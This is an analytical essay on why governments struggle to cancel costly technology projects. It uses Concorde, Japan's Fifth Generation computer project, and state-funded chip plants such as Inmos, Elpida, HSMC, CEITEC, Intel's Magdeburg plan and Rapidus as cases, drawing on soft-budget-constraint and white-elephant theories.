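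Rippon had been a junior aviation minister when Concorde began, so he fits Staw's theory of self-justification. But one minister is weak evidence for the theory, and Benn, who had no part in the original decision, later fought harder for the aircraft than Rippon did. It is also uncertain how much the missing advice mattered. The Treasury had opposed Concorde since 1962, so nobody in the Cabinet can have thought it a sound investment. Kelsey claims only that Heath never had the right information at the right time, not that he would certainly have cancelled Concorde if he had known all the facts.

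Heath complained that his new ministers had not grasped the problem and that nobody in government could analyse it across departments. He wanted Concorde compared with the BAC 3-11, a large subsonic airliner that the British Aircraft Corporation hoped to build. Trend led a review that September, but it considered Concorde largely in isolation. In December the Cabinet cancelled the BAC 3-11. Ministers accepted that it would have been good for the industry, but they could not afford it alongside Concorde.

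In March 1969 ministers wanted to leave Airbus, partly to make room for the BAC 3-11. They then worried that leaving Concorde as well would make Britain look unserious about European cooperation, which gave them a reason to keep it. Concorde's cost later helped to end the BAC 3-11 project. The government had given up its stake in two subsonic airliners and kept the supersonic one that its own officials thought uneconomic. The BAC 3-11 might have failed too, against competitors including Airbus's aircraft, but it was at least designed for the market that airlines were moving into.

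### From 150 aircraft to sixteen

In 1971 Heath created a small unit, the Central Policy Review Staff, to give the Cabinet the kind of advice he had missed. Its head, Lord Rothschild, reported on Concorde that November. He called the aircraft a commercial disaster but still recommended whole-hearted public commitment to it.

Cancelling had become harder for two reasons in the seventeen months since the ministry's paper. The government had rescued Rolls-Royce, which made Concorde's engines, from bankruptcy in February 1971, and cancelling would have cast doubt on its promise to make the company work. The negotiations to join the EEC were also under way again. Kelsey slightly overstates the difficulty in thinking that the chance to cancel had gone by then, because the same government came close to cancelling two years later.

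It changed its mind because of the market. In January 1973 Pan American and TWA gave up their options, and by the end of the year even the manufacturers expected to sell only about forty of the existing design. They asked for another £150 million to make the aircraft quieter and extend its range. They said they could then sell at least 130, and proposed building 100 by 1982. Officials from several departments, including the Treasury and the Foreign Office, rejected the plan because they doubted that even the improved Concorde would sell. They recommended spending as little as possible to bring fourteen into airline service, although the factories in Bristol and Toulouse had been equipped to build three a month.

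Michael Heseltine, the minister for aerospace, wanted to scrap Concorde outright. Kelsey's *History Suggests Treasury Control is Sometimes for the Best* quotes him as arguing that building only sixteen would be a "masked cancellation". By early 1974 French and British officials had jointly concluded that circumstances had changed in the way Benn and Chamant had defined. The Conservative government had decided to cancel Concorde if the French agreed, but then it, too, lost an election.

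Benn came back as industry secretary. He represented a Bristol constituency and was devoted to the aircraft, having flown on many of its early proving flights, according to the London Review of Books' *love that bird*. He published the officials' gloomy figures but argued for continuing anyway, telling the Cabinet that Concorde was the only British product "supremely better than anything else on offer in the world". Some 21,000 people in Britain were working on it by then, a speaker told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1974).

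The money at stake had shrunk as well. Hansard records that in June 1974 a Treasury minister, Joel Barnett, gave Parliament an estimate of how finishing the sixteen aircraft, rather than cancelling, would affect the balance of payments up to 1986. He estimated a loss of about £30 million if only the nine already on order were sold, and a gain of about £10 million if five more were sold abroad. These figures excluded part of the cost to the taxpayer and the value of what the workers might otherwise have made, but they meant that ministers could no longer expect cancellation to save much foreign currency. In July Wilson and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, settled the matter in about fifteen minutes, according to Ken Binning, who then ran the project for the British government.

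### How much each tie mattered

The treaty mattered most in 1965 and 1968, when ministers who wanted to leave the project stayed in largely because of legal advice. In 1970 two departments favoured cancelling despite the treaty, and by 1974 Britain and France had agreed on a way to leave together. By then the treaty was no longer the main obstacle, although British officials still thought the French would probably sue if Britain left alone.

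Relations with France and entry to the EEC were separate considerations. Jenkins thought EEC membership had little influence on the 1965 decision, because the Wilson government was not yet keen to join. Ministers were then worried about Britain's reputation as a partner, though perhaps more than they needed to be, since France withdrew from a joint military aircraft project in 1967 and, as Michell noted, suffered no penalty. Entry to the EEC probably had its greatest effect in 1971, when negotiations were under way. It cannot explain why Concorde survived in 1974, because Britain had joined the year before.

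Jobs mattered more and more because the project created them. In 1962 ministers had a paper saying that the aircraft was not indispensable to the industry, at least in the short term. By the early 1970s more than 24,000 people in Britain were working on it. Michell remembered employment as less important than Europe and technological leadership for most of the period he saw. But in 1974, with Britain in the EEC and no market left for the aircraft, jobs and pride in it were the strongest remaining arguments. Brian Trubshaw, the test pilot, recalled that somebody at a mass meeting at Filton passed Benn a note saying "your job depends on us and we depend on you".

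The rescue of Rolls-Royce could not have affected any decision before February 1971, and it seems to have mattered mainly to Rothschild's report that November.

No single constraint kept Britain in the project throughout. New ones formed as old ones weakened, which is why waiting for a better moment to cancel worked so badly. Michell added that the yearly cost, though large, was never crippling, and that people always felt all would be well if Britain could just get past the next difficulty.

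Elections also helped the project survive. In 1964 the Conservatives planned another review later that year, in 1970 Labour intended to cancel after polling day, and in 1974 the Conservatives were ready to stop if France agreed. All three governments lost office first. The new ministers had to learn the subject from the beginning, while the engineers and unions remained in place.

### Did Whitehall learn anything?

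"Two British Errors", a 1977 paper by the economist David Henderson, called Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, a British design of nuclear power station, two of the three worst civil investment decisions in history. Henderson, who had worked in the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s, put their combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. He blamed government engineers for dominating the advice that ministers received, and a culture of administrative good manners in which departments kept their doubts to themselves and no official was personally answerable for bad advice. He thought the worst part was that nobody had learned anything from the two projects.

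The total is not fully reliable. Up to £2.1 billion of it came from the reactors, and Henderson calculated that part by assuming that Britain could have built American reactors cheaply instead. The one Britain did build, at Sizewell, cost about two and a half times what his assumptions implied, according to Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*. The Concorde figure is more reliable because the alternative was not building the aircraft.

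*The Retreat from 'High Technology' in Post-War Britain* (Kelsey, 2023) accepts much of Henderson's account of how the mistakes happened but disputes the claim that Whitehall learned nothing. Kelsey argues that building only sixteen aircraft, when officials in the mid-1960s had assumed 150, was effectively a cancellation. Kelsey attributes the change of mind to experts inside the state who were worried about economics and industry, rather than to outside pressure from environmentalists or free-market ideologues.

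Kelsey is right to credit officials with having become better at saying no, although Pan American's withdrawal had made it easy to refuse to build 100 aircraft that nobody had ordered. The manufacturers were still promising 130 sales for another £150 million, and a government in the mood of 1962 might well have believed them.

But the masked cancellation came too late to save most of the money. Development costs had already reached £1,065 million by 1973, according to an account published by San José State University, compared with the £150–170 million that the Cabinet expected in 1962. Cutting the production run avoided further losses on aircraft that would not sell, but could not recover what the two countries had spent on development. Kelsey notes that the public had come to see Concorde as a great national success, which was one reason why governments feared cancelling it. A government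 that ends a project while appearing to complete it does nothing to correct that impression, and its successors may face the same fear.

### The American supersonic airliner

The United States did cancel its supersonic airliner, which was larger and faster than Concorde and which Boeing was developing mostly with public money. President Nixon wanted to continue, but in March 1971 Congress refused to fund it any further.

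Kelsey suggests that the Americans found it easier to cancel their supersonic airliner because they had just landed men on the moon. The British saw supersonic airliners as one of the few fields in which they led the Americans, so cancelling Concorde would have hurt their pride more. That is plausible, but other differences may have mattered as much. The Americans had no partner and no treaty. Boeing had not finished a prototype, whereas Concorde had been flying for two years. Congress could also withhold the money without the president's consent. In Britain, the ministers who sponsored Concorde also decided what the Cabinet read about it, and repeated parliamentary inquiries had little apparent effect. With only two cases, nobody can say which difference was decisive. But jobs and national prestige were also at stake in Boeing's project, so they were not always enough to prevent cancellation.

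The American decision did not help Concorde. By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved 74 Concordes, and many had also reserved the American aircraft, largely because they feared being left behind by competitors. Sir George Edwards, the head of the British Aircraft Corporation, called the reservations "phoney orders". They cost the airlines little, and the airlines had less reason to keep them once the American rival was gone.

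## Fifth-generation computing: one technical path and a fixed end date

Unlike the Concorde treaty, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had an end date from the start. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched it in 1982 as a ten-year project and spent ¥54.15 billion on it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to about $417 million. The research centre closed in March 1995, three years after the original end date. By then, annual spending had fallen by more than four fifths.

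The fifth-generation project is a borderline case of catch-up. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the centre, who wrote that Japanese computers had by then drawn level with the best foreign ones and that officials wanted to do original research instead of catching up. Foreign critics had accused Japan of living off other countries' ideas. Like Concorde's backers, the planners hoped to leap ahead. But they still had to beat whatever ordinary computers could do by 1992, so progress in those computers could hurt them as badly as it could hurt a project trying to catch up.

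### A computer for drawing conclusions

A conventional program is a list of instructions that the computer follows in order. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the facts are that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The computer can then infer that Anna is Carla's grandparent. The best-known logic language was Prolog. The planners believed that machines that could make such inferences very fast, from large stores of knowledge, would be the basis of future computing.

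The planners also thought the project would need a new kind of hardware. Most computers then had a single processor that executed one instruction at a time. The planners wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors drawing inferences simultaneously, at a combined rate of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). An inference here is roughly one use of a rule. The best Prolog systems of the time reached 40,000 LIPS, according to Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, one of several assessments that foreign scientists wrote in June 1992.

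MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the work. The first three years cost about ¥8 billion, and ICOT used them to develop basic tools, including a workstation built specially for logic programs. The next four years cost about ¥22 billion, and ICOT's engineers moved from single processors to parallel machines. The final stage was meant to produce the full prototype and the software to run on it. Its three planned years cost about ¥21 billion, and MITI added a fourth, at ¥3.6 billion, for evaluation and improvements.

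Prolog turned out to be poorly suited to parallel machines. It searches for an answer by trying one rule and, if that fails, going back to try another. This is awkward when many processors work at once, because some may already have acted on a step that another has to undo. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a language in which the computer commits to one rule whose conditions hold and discards the alternatives. ICOT based its main language, KL1, on this idea.

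Furukawa considered Ueda's language the project's most important achievement. Warren admired it too, but thought ICOT had given up a lot for it. KL1 had no built-in way to search for solutions, a large part of Prolog's appeal, and programmers had to specify how to divide the work among processors. Warren judged it unsuitable for most users' programs.

The hardware met its target, with a measured speed of 150 million logical inferences per second (Feigenbaum and Shrobe 1993). Warren and Tärnlund both pointed out in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that an inference in KL1 does slightly less work than one in Prolog, but Warren still counted the result as a more than thousandfold advance. A theorem prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors and settled some open problems in a branch of algebra. Another program predicted the possible judgments in a criminal case. But these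 were demonstrations, and Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that nobody had put the applications into everyday use.

### Ordinary workstations catch up

By 1992 the special hardware was losing its advantage. Warren reported that new commercial microprocessors already equalled or beat ICOT's specialised workstations at running logic programs, and thought that commercial parallel computers might come close to the large prototype if someone ported the software.

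ICOT soon produced the figures to check this. It wrote KLIC, a system that translated KL1 programs into C, a standard language that almost any computer could run. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) reports that KLIC reached 3.7 million LIPS on a single workstation with one of Digital Equipment's new Alpha chips. Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 LIPS for each processor in the parallel prototype. The workstation was therefore about eighteen times as fast as one of ICOT's custom processors, and forty such workstations would have matched the whole machine on paper.

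The comparison favors the workstations, because each worked alone while the prototype's processors had to coordinate. Forty linked workstations would have run at less than forty times the speed of one. But ICOT had spent a decade designing processors for this one job, and computer companies now sold faster ones.

ICOT's designers had improved their hardware quickly. The processor in their first workstation needed more than ten circuit boards, the one in their second needed three, and a processor in the parallel machine fitted on one. But commercial chipmakers improved their hardware faster and could spread the cost over far more customers. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that Japanese firms had no experience of designing microprocessors when the project began, so critics could fairly call it naive to try to leapfrog companies that had it.

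### Technical lock-in

Technical lock-in occurs when engineers design the parts of a system to fit one another, so that replacing one part means replacing others. ICOT had written its operating system and main applications in KL1, and they ran only on its own machines. When it began giving its software away over the internet in August 1992, researchers elsewhere could download large programs but had no computers that could run them.

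However, moving away from ICOT's own hardware cost less than this suggests. The follow-on project that produced KLIC began in April 1993 with about 40 researchers at ICOT and 50 people from companies, and it released a first version that November. Its budget was ¥1.3 billion a year, compared with ¥7.2 billion for the original project in 1991. If ICOT could separate its software from its hardware that cheaply in 1993, the technical cost of switching can't be the main reason it had not done so earlier.

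The plan was probably a bigger obstacle. Warren complained that MITI had run a research project as if it were an industrial development project, fixing its length, phases, milestones and hardware in advance. A manager who has promised a thousand-processor inference machine by 1992 cannot deliver a compiler for somebody else's workstation instead, even if the compiler would be more useful.

ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes a more flexible arrangement. ICOT was to make detailed plans for each stage only at the end of the previous one, and the budget was to depend on the previous stage's results. As described, this is close to a stage gate, a scheduled review at which a project must meet a stated test to receive more money. The two accounts are compatible if the reviews measured progress towards an inference machine. ICOT was making good progress towards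 one and could change a great deal along the way, including its main programming language. But it lacked a regular comparison with the best alternative. As late as 1992, Warren and Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, were asking it to compare its results with conventional technology.

Research was also shifting from logic towards neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following human-written rules. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) defends the original choice, arguing that there was no alternative to logic in 1982 and that neural networks were still "a good seven years away". That is a fair defence of the 1982 decision, but by the same estimate neural networks became an alternative in 1989, just as MITI began a final stage that would cost almost ¥25 billion.

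There is a good case for choosing one approach and staying with it. Gallaire, who had run a similar European laboratory and made the same choice there, thought it was the right way to learn about a technology that nobody yet understood. Tärnlund argued that committing early may constrain some researchers but gives them time to build something that works. A laboratory that changed direction with every new fashion would never have finished a parallel machine. But these arguments support sticking with logic programming more than they support building special computers to run it, and Tärnlund accepted that ICOT could have obtained several of its results with hardware already on the market.

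### Why so few people fought the end date

Closing the project threatened very few jobs. In 1991 ICOT had 90 researchers, and about 500 more people worked for it at contractors. Concorde had more than 24,000 British workers at a similar stage of disillusionment. Most of ICOT's researchers also had jobs to go back to, because Japan's computer makers had lent them for about three years at a time. Many had stayed for four or five years and were already due to return. By April 1993 ICOT was down to 40 researchers and 50 contract staff.

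In the stopping rule's terms, this gave the project a positive salvage value. When it ended, trained engineers returned to firms that could use them, and there was no partner to compensate or factory to close. About 30 researchers moved to major universities, and several universities later took the machines.

The firms had little reason to lobby for more. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that they had become disenchanted because ICOT used a language outside the mainstream and had not produced a stream of applications that customers wanted. A committee that MITI appointed to assess the results rated them highly as research, but concluded that they were too far from what the market needed for companies to sell products based on them within a few years.

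Some scientists wanted the work to continue. Warren and Gallaire both recommended it, and Clark (1992), in another *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, warned that the achievements would otherwise have much less impact. Tick proposed a permanent national institute of computer science, but expected few supporters because no university, company or national laboratory would gain from it individually. MITI funded the work for two more years at a much lower level. Uchida, who managed research at ICOT, said one purpose of the extension was a "soft-landing".

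The staffing arrangement that made ICOT easy to close also made it a worse laboratory. As Warren understood it, ICOT could not choose most of its staff and lost many of them just as they became experienced. A government that wanted the best research would hire good people permanently, but those people would then have a reason to oppose closing the institute.

### Failure, training or the wrong goal

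The foreign evaluators mostly called the project a success, but they were not neutral. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) explains that the institute had invited scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, partly to thank them. Warren's group had built on ICOT's work and offered to collaborate on the next phase. Their praise therefore deserves less weight than their criticisms. Several evaluators independently criticized the special hardware and the shortage of real uses.

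ICOT met its written target for the prototype, so by that standard MITI did not abandon the project. But if the goal was to put intelligent machines into use across the economy, the project failed. Gallaire had never believed in the wider plan, but had expected some of the technology to be in use by the end, and found very little.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object to judging the project by its sales. They argue that MITI never meant it to make Japanese industry more competitive, and was paying for basic research that would benefit other countries too. ICOT did invite foreign visitors, publish its results and give away its programs. But the software needed special machines and could not be run in the rest of the world, which is odd if the aim was to benefit other countries. The machines make more sense as an attempt to establish a new kind of computer.

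Training is the strongest part of the defence. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, said that engineers from rival companies got to know one another and university researchers there, and that an unusually high proportion earned doctorates. In an *Evaluation Report* for the same workshop, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel wrote that hundreds of young researchers had learned the state of the art through ICOT. These are real benefits, although Tick conceded that the engineers could probably have gained their experience of microprocessor design on a more conventional machine.

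Later historians have asked why so many people remember an openly published research project as a failed attack on American industry. Tokyo College's *The Next Generation Computer*, a University of Tokyo research project, notes that many histories take the viewpoint of the American computer industry and its AI researchers, although "AI" did not mean quite the same thing in Japan. This helps correct the idea that Japan tried to dominate the world market and failed, but it does not change the verdict on the hardware that ICOT's own supporters had reached by 1992.

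### The programmes that fear of Japan set off

In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, Garvey (2020) argues that Japan's 1981 announcement of the fifth-generation project started a global arms race in AI that lasted more than a decade. Many American experts presented the project as a threat to the US lead in computing, and Feigenbaum co-wrote a book in 1983 urging an organised American response. Governments were starting catch-up projects in response to a machine that was still only a plan and would later have few users.

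The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Department of Defense spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than twice what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project. The initiative's managers hoped to develop machine intelligence within ten years by funding everything from chips to AI software. They did not succeed, and in the late 1980s they cut back on AI and put more effort into fast general-purpose parallel computers. Because the initiative had never depended on a single architecture, they could give up its original goal and still run the programme for its full term.

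Britain sent a mission to Tokyo in October 1981 to explore working with the Japanese, then set up its own Alvey Programme, which funded joint research by companies and universities in several areas of computing from 1984 to 1990. A committee under Sir Austin Bide proposed a large successor in 1986, but the government would not fund it anywhere near that scale. By 1992, according to Warren, the British industry department would support research only if companies paid half, and he thought they were unlikely to do so for work as far from commercial use as ICOT's.

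### Limiting the loss or postponing the choice

The end date limited spending on logic machines. MITI spent about ¥51 billion in the ten years it had planned and another ¥6.2 billion in the next three, including the follow-on project. That is an overrun of about 12 per cent, far below the average for early American military aircraft and missiles. The comparison is uneven because missile builders generally had to keep spending until the weapon worked, whereas ICOT could stop with its applications unfinished. But being able to stop is the advantage of a fixed term for a government worried about an open-ended bill.

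By the time the committee's final evaluation appeared in 1994, MITI had already started the Real World Computing programme, which was also to last about ten years. Treleaven had read the planning documents and thought they were almost identical to the Fifth Generation plan, with "logic" changed to "neural networks". He meant this as a compliment to the original plan, but it also suggests that MITI had changed the technology it backed without reconsidering whether a ten-year national programme was the best way to back it.

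The change of technology was still valuable. Today's frontier AI models are neural networks, so MITI's second choice was in the right field, though about two decades before neural networks came to dominate AI. The new programme also became known for software that joined ordinary PCs into powerful clusters, nearly the opposite of ICOT's approach to hardware. An institute with permanent staff and its own computers to protect might have found that change much harder.

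A fixed term therefore seems to limit how much a government loses on one approach, but not how often it tries again. Japan later backed other national computing projects, including the K supercomputer and the chipmaker Rapidus. A successor is not inevitable, though, as the British government turned down most of what its advisers wanted to follow Alvey. When a programme expires, a government can decline to fund a successor without having to cancel anything, and supporters have to ask for new money instead of defending what they already have.

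But a fixed term can also protect a project until the term ends. Although MITI had to negotiate ICOT's budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, officials who know that a project will end in 1992 have less reason to oppose it in 1989. Nearly half the total budget was still unspent by then, and commercial processors were improving quickly. MITI could have kept the same end date and made the final stage also depend on whether ICOT's machines ran useful programs better than the best computers on sale.

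## Chip factories and the expectation of rescue

The Fifth Generation project was easy to close because most of its engineers could return to jobs at the firms that had lent them. Chip factories aren't bound by a treaty between partners, as Concorde was, and they employ few people relative to their cost. Governments still find them hard to stop, mainly because of the timing of their costs and income.

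### Why an unfinished plant looks worth finishing

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon discs, called wafers, and cuts each disc into chips. Its owner spends most of the money before selling any chips. A leading-edge plant must bring more than 200 machines into use together, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper. Once the machines are in place, running them costs far less than buying them did, so a plant can be worth running even at prices too low to ever repay the cost of building it.

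The machines also lose value quickly. Chip companies usually write them off over about five years, because by then competitors are making finer circuits. If a government pauses a half-equipped plant for two years to reconsider the project, the machines will be two years older and less suited to the current market.

A plant's losses also depend on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a plant spends $15,000 processing a wafer that holds 300 chips, and each working chip sells for $100. At a yield of 30 per cent, the wafer brings in $9,000 and the plant loses $6,000 on it. At 90 per cent, it brings in $27,000. New processes usually start with poor yields, so a plant that will eventually succeed can lose as much in its first year as one that never will. The speed at which yields improve is much better evidence of whether a plant will succeed, but manufacturers rarely publish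 it.

When the managers of a new plant ask for more money, they can truthfully tell the minister that most of the bill is already paid, that the machines are getting older, and that everybody loses money at this stage.

### A rescue that makes sense every time

János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, noticed in the 1970s that state firms in socialist economies rarely went bankrupt. If they overspent, the state gave them a subsidy, a loan or a better price. Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that a funder will rescue a project that overspends. A subsidy alone does not create one. If a government pays a firm £100 million and the firm believes it will get no more, its budget constraint is hard.

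Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin gave the standard explanation in 1995 for why a funder would keep rescuing projects it wishes it had never started. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) sets out a simplified version. A funder receives proposals for two kinds of project and can't tell them apart. A fast project costs 1 and is finished after one period. A slow project also costs 1, but turns out to be unfinished and needs another 1. If either kind returns 1.5 when complete, the fast project makes a profit of 0.5 and the slow one loses 0.5, so nobody should start a slow one.

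But the funder has already paid the first 1 when it discovers that a project is slow. If it stops, it loses the whole 1, whereas paying a second 1 returns 1.5 and reduces its total loss to 0.5. Refinancing is the right decision, and it is consistent with the stopping rule.

The promoters know this too. They gain something personally from a finished project, such as money or reputation, and suffer if it is left half done. They will propose fast projects either way, but slow ones only if they expect the funder to pay again. If half of the proposals are slow, the losses will cancel out the profits. If more than half are slow, the funder would do better to close the whole programme, including the good projects.

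In this account, nobody is biased or makes a wrong estimate after the first period, unlike the engineers who kept estimating that their project was £6 billion from completion. The funder's decision is sensible, but it does damage because others expect the funder to decide that way.

A funder could promise never to refinance, but promoters would have little reason to believe the promise, since breaking it would leave the funder 0.5 better off. Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money between lenders, so that the first cannot afford the second payment. The first lender then has to share the proceeds with a second, so it has less reason to supervise the project closely, and a badly supervised project returns less. If the expected return falls from 1.5 to 0.9, the second lender will refuse to put in 1. The arrangement works because it makes a rescue less profitable, and promoters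 of slow projects can see that in advance.

Governments have the opposite problem, because they usually care about more than the return. If ministers value a plant's jobs at 0.3, they will pay another 1 to finish it even if it returns only 0.8. Maskin and Xu point out that such a funder will rescue more projects than a bank would, and that making state firms compete for customers won't fix this if the state still finances them.

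In the model, a government that is tough about funding also deters worthwhile slow projects. Suppose the slow project returned 2.5 instead of 1.5. It would be well worth its total cost of 2, but promoters who expected the government to refuse more funding after the first period would never propose it. A new chip plant is a slow project even if everything goes well. A government with a completely hard budget constraint would probably never build one, even if it were worth building.

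### Projects that only one party would finish

Dewatripont and Maskin's funder would escape the soft budget constraint if it could, but the political economists James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik think many politicians like it. In *White Elephants* (2017), they define a white elephant as a project that costs society more than it is worth, and argue that its inefficiency makes it politically useful.

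Their argument starts from the fact that voters don't trust promises. Suppose a factory costs the country 5 a year to run and is worth 6 to the region around it. Any government would keep it open, so the region's voters have no special reason to support the party that built it. Now suppose it is worth only 3 to the region. A party that counts the region's income double, because its supporters live there, will value the factory at 6 and keep it open, while its rivals will value it at 3 and close it. People who depend on the factory therefore have a strong reason to vote for the party that built it.

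Robinson and Torvik (2009) apply the same idea to rescues in *A political economy theory of the soft budget constraint*. They argue that a politician may knowingly fund a bad project, expecting to bail it out, because supporters can believe the promise of a future bailout. They also find that dictators who are more secure in power will do this more.

Unlike the model of fast and slow projects, the theory explains why governments start projects that they know to be bad. Robinson and Torvik's examples include a battery factory that Zambia's state development corporation built at Mansa, although its own feasibility study had found the site uneconomic. The theory also predicts that bad projects should stop when power changes hands. In Kenya, the share of road spending that went to President Kenyatta's home base fell from 44 per cent to 16 per cent within six years of Daniel arap Moi replacing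 him, while the share for Moi's own base rose from 32 to 67 per cent. Roads are not necessarily white elephants, however, so this is clearer evidence of favouritism than of a preference for wasteful projects.

Concorde fits the prediction badly, since Labour and Conservative governments both kept it going. Chip factories are a better test because governments have ended several of them in quite different ways.

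### Inmos and Elpida: rescued, then sold

Inmos was Britain's attempt to mass-produce memory chips. James Callaghan's Labour government set it up in 1978 through the National Enterprise Board, a state holding company, and promised it £50 million in two equal instalments. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took office the next year. They disliked state ownership and could have withheld the second instalment. After months of argument they paid it in 1980, on condition that Inmos built its British factory in South Wales, where jobs were scarce, instead of in Bristol, where the company wanted it.

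This is poor evidence for Robinson and Torvik's account, because a rival party paid for a project it would not have started. The model of fast and slow projects fits better, because by 1980 Inmos had designers and products but no British factory, and stopping would have wasted most of the first £25 million. The condition about Wales also shows that ministers counted jobs as part of the value of finishing.

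In 1984, during a boom in memory chips, the government sold its 76 per cent stake in Inmos to the British company Thorn EMI for about £95 million. It had invested roughly £65 million in equity and guaranteed some loans. Taxpayers came out ahead in cash, but the government gave up on owning a national champion in chips. Memory prices collapsed the following year, and Thorn EMI bore the losses until it sold Inmos to the Franco-Italian chipmaker SGS-Thomson in 1989. Ministers made a profit largely because they sold at the top of the market to a buyer who was more hopeful than they were. If they had waited another year, they might have been unable to find a buyer and faced a request for more money.

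Japan's Elpida faced the same problem in a bad market. NEC and Hitachi formed it in 1999 by merging their memory businesses, and it became the country's last maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. When prices collapsed in the financial crisis, the industry ministry approved a rescue. The state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought ¥30 billion of shares in 2009. The government guaranteed most of that sum, and commercial banks lent much more.

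Less than three years later, Elpida needed to refinance its debts again. The yen was strong, memory chip prices were low, and this time the lenders would not continue without a new partner to share the burden. Elpida could not find one in time and filed for bankruptcy protection on 27 February 2012, owing about ¥448 billion. The American company Micron bought it in 2013 for about ¥200 billion, most of it payable in instalments to the creditors.

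The second request failed much as Dewatripont and Maskin would expect. The Development Bank was only one of many creditors, and none of them wanted to put in money that would mostly protect the others. Japan lost its national champion but kept the factory in Hiroshima, which Micron still runs with Japanese subsidies. Taxpayers lost about ¥28 billion, a small sum compared with Elpida's debts. The case also shows how much salvage value a working plant can have, because Micron wanted the machines and the engineers regardless of who had paid for them.

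### Wuhan and Porto Alegre: when the state is the only funder

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) never had a working plant. It was founded in 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) on making chips almost as advanced as the best then available. A private company with no record in chipmaking held 90 per cent of the shares but had contributed no capital. A district government in Wuhan held the other 10 per cent. HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as its chief executive. It also bought an advanced lithography machine, the tool that prints the circuits, and soon mortgaged it to a local bank.

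By the end of 2019, investment had reached about 15 billion yuan by the district's count, and contractors were suing over unpaid bills. In July 2020 the district warned publicly that the project was short of money and might stall. The district took over HSMC that November and dismissed the staff early in 2021.

HSMC was a strong candidate for rescue under a soft budget constraint, but the central government did not step in. China had set up a national chip investment fund with 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and a second with 204 billion in 2019, and it created a third with 344 billion in 2024. HSMC's promoters, however, had apparently expected a rescue from a district that could not afford one. In October 2020 the central government's planning agency warned that officials who backed chip projects would answer for large losses.

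China could let HSMC fail because it had other chipmakers, including SMIC, which its national funds were already backing. It could abandon one company without giving up the goal of making advanced chips at home. A country with only one national champion would end its whole programme by closing that company. HSMC's collapse shows only that a state that spends very generously can still refuse to rescue a particular plant. China's funds may well have wasted a great deal elsewhere, and investigators detained several of their managers on suspicion of corruption in 2022.

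Brazil backed one small chipmaker, CEITEC, which the federal government created in Porto Alegre in 2008, under President Lula. It designed and made simple chips such as electronic tags for tracking cattle. Its production technology was about two decades behind the frontier, so it aimed more to give Brazil a foothold in the industry than to match the leaders. Its revenue never came close to covering its costs, and by 2020 the company had received roughly R$800 million of federal money.

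Jair Bolsonaro's government ordered the liquidation of Ceitec, Brazil's state-owned chipmaker, in December 2020. The federal audit court suspended the process in September 2021, after many of the staff had left. Lula returned to office in January 2023, and his government formally reversed the liquidation that November.

Ideology is the simplest explanation for what happened to CEITEC, because the two presidents disagreed about state companies in general. The case also fits Robinson and Torvik's prediction, since one party built the plant, its rivals tried to shut it, and the first party saved it on returning to power. But CEITEC employed fewer than 200 people, far too few to swing a national election. Stopping and restarting was probably worse than either keeping the plant open or closing it for good, because Brazil paid for the liquidation, lost experienced engineers, and then had to pay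 to rebuild what it had broken up.

### Magdeburg: a company with its own money at stake

Intel announced in March 2022 that it would build two leading-edge factories in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany. By June 2023 the planned investment had grown from €17 billion to €30 billion, and the German government had raised its promised subsidy from €6.8 billion to nearly €10 billion. In September 2024 Intel, which was losing money and market share, postponed the project for about two years. In July 2025 the new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff there would be no more blank cheques, and Intel cancelled the project.

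Intel had not begun building the factories and Germany had not paid the subsidy, so the public lost little beyond the cost of preparing the site. German ministers would probably have continued, since they had already increased their offer once and wanted the jobs and a European source of advanced chips. But the decision was Intel's, and the company would have had to find the other €20 billion. A subsidy covering a third of the cost was not enough to make unwanted factories worth building.

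This is a good argument for making companies pay a large share, but the government then gives up control over whether it gets a plant at all. A private company's budget constraint can also be softer than it looks. A month after dropping Magdeburg, Intel agreed to sell a stake of about 10 per cent to the American government for $8.9 billion. Washington was now helping to pay for a company it considered too important to lose, but had no reason to pay for a factory in Germany.

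### Rapidus

Japan is now running a much larger version of the experiment. In 2022, eight companies, including Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and the telephone company NTT, founded Rapidus to make "2-nanometre" chips, the most advanced generation then planned, at a new plant in Chitose on the northern island of Hokkaido. Japanese factories were several generations behind at the time. Rapidus licensed its basic process from IBM and plans to work as a foundry, making chips to other companies' designs, a business that TSMC dominates.

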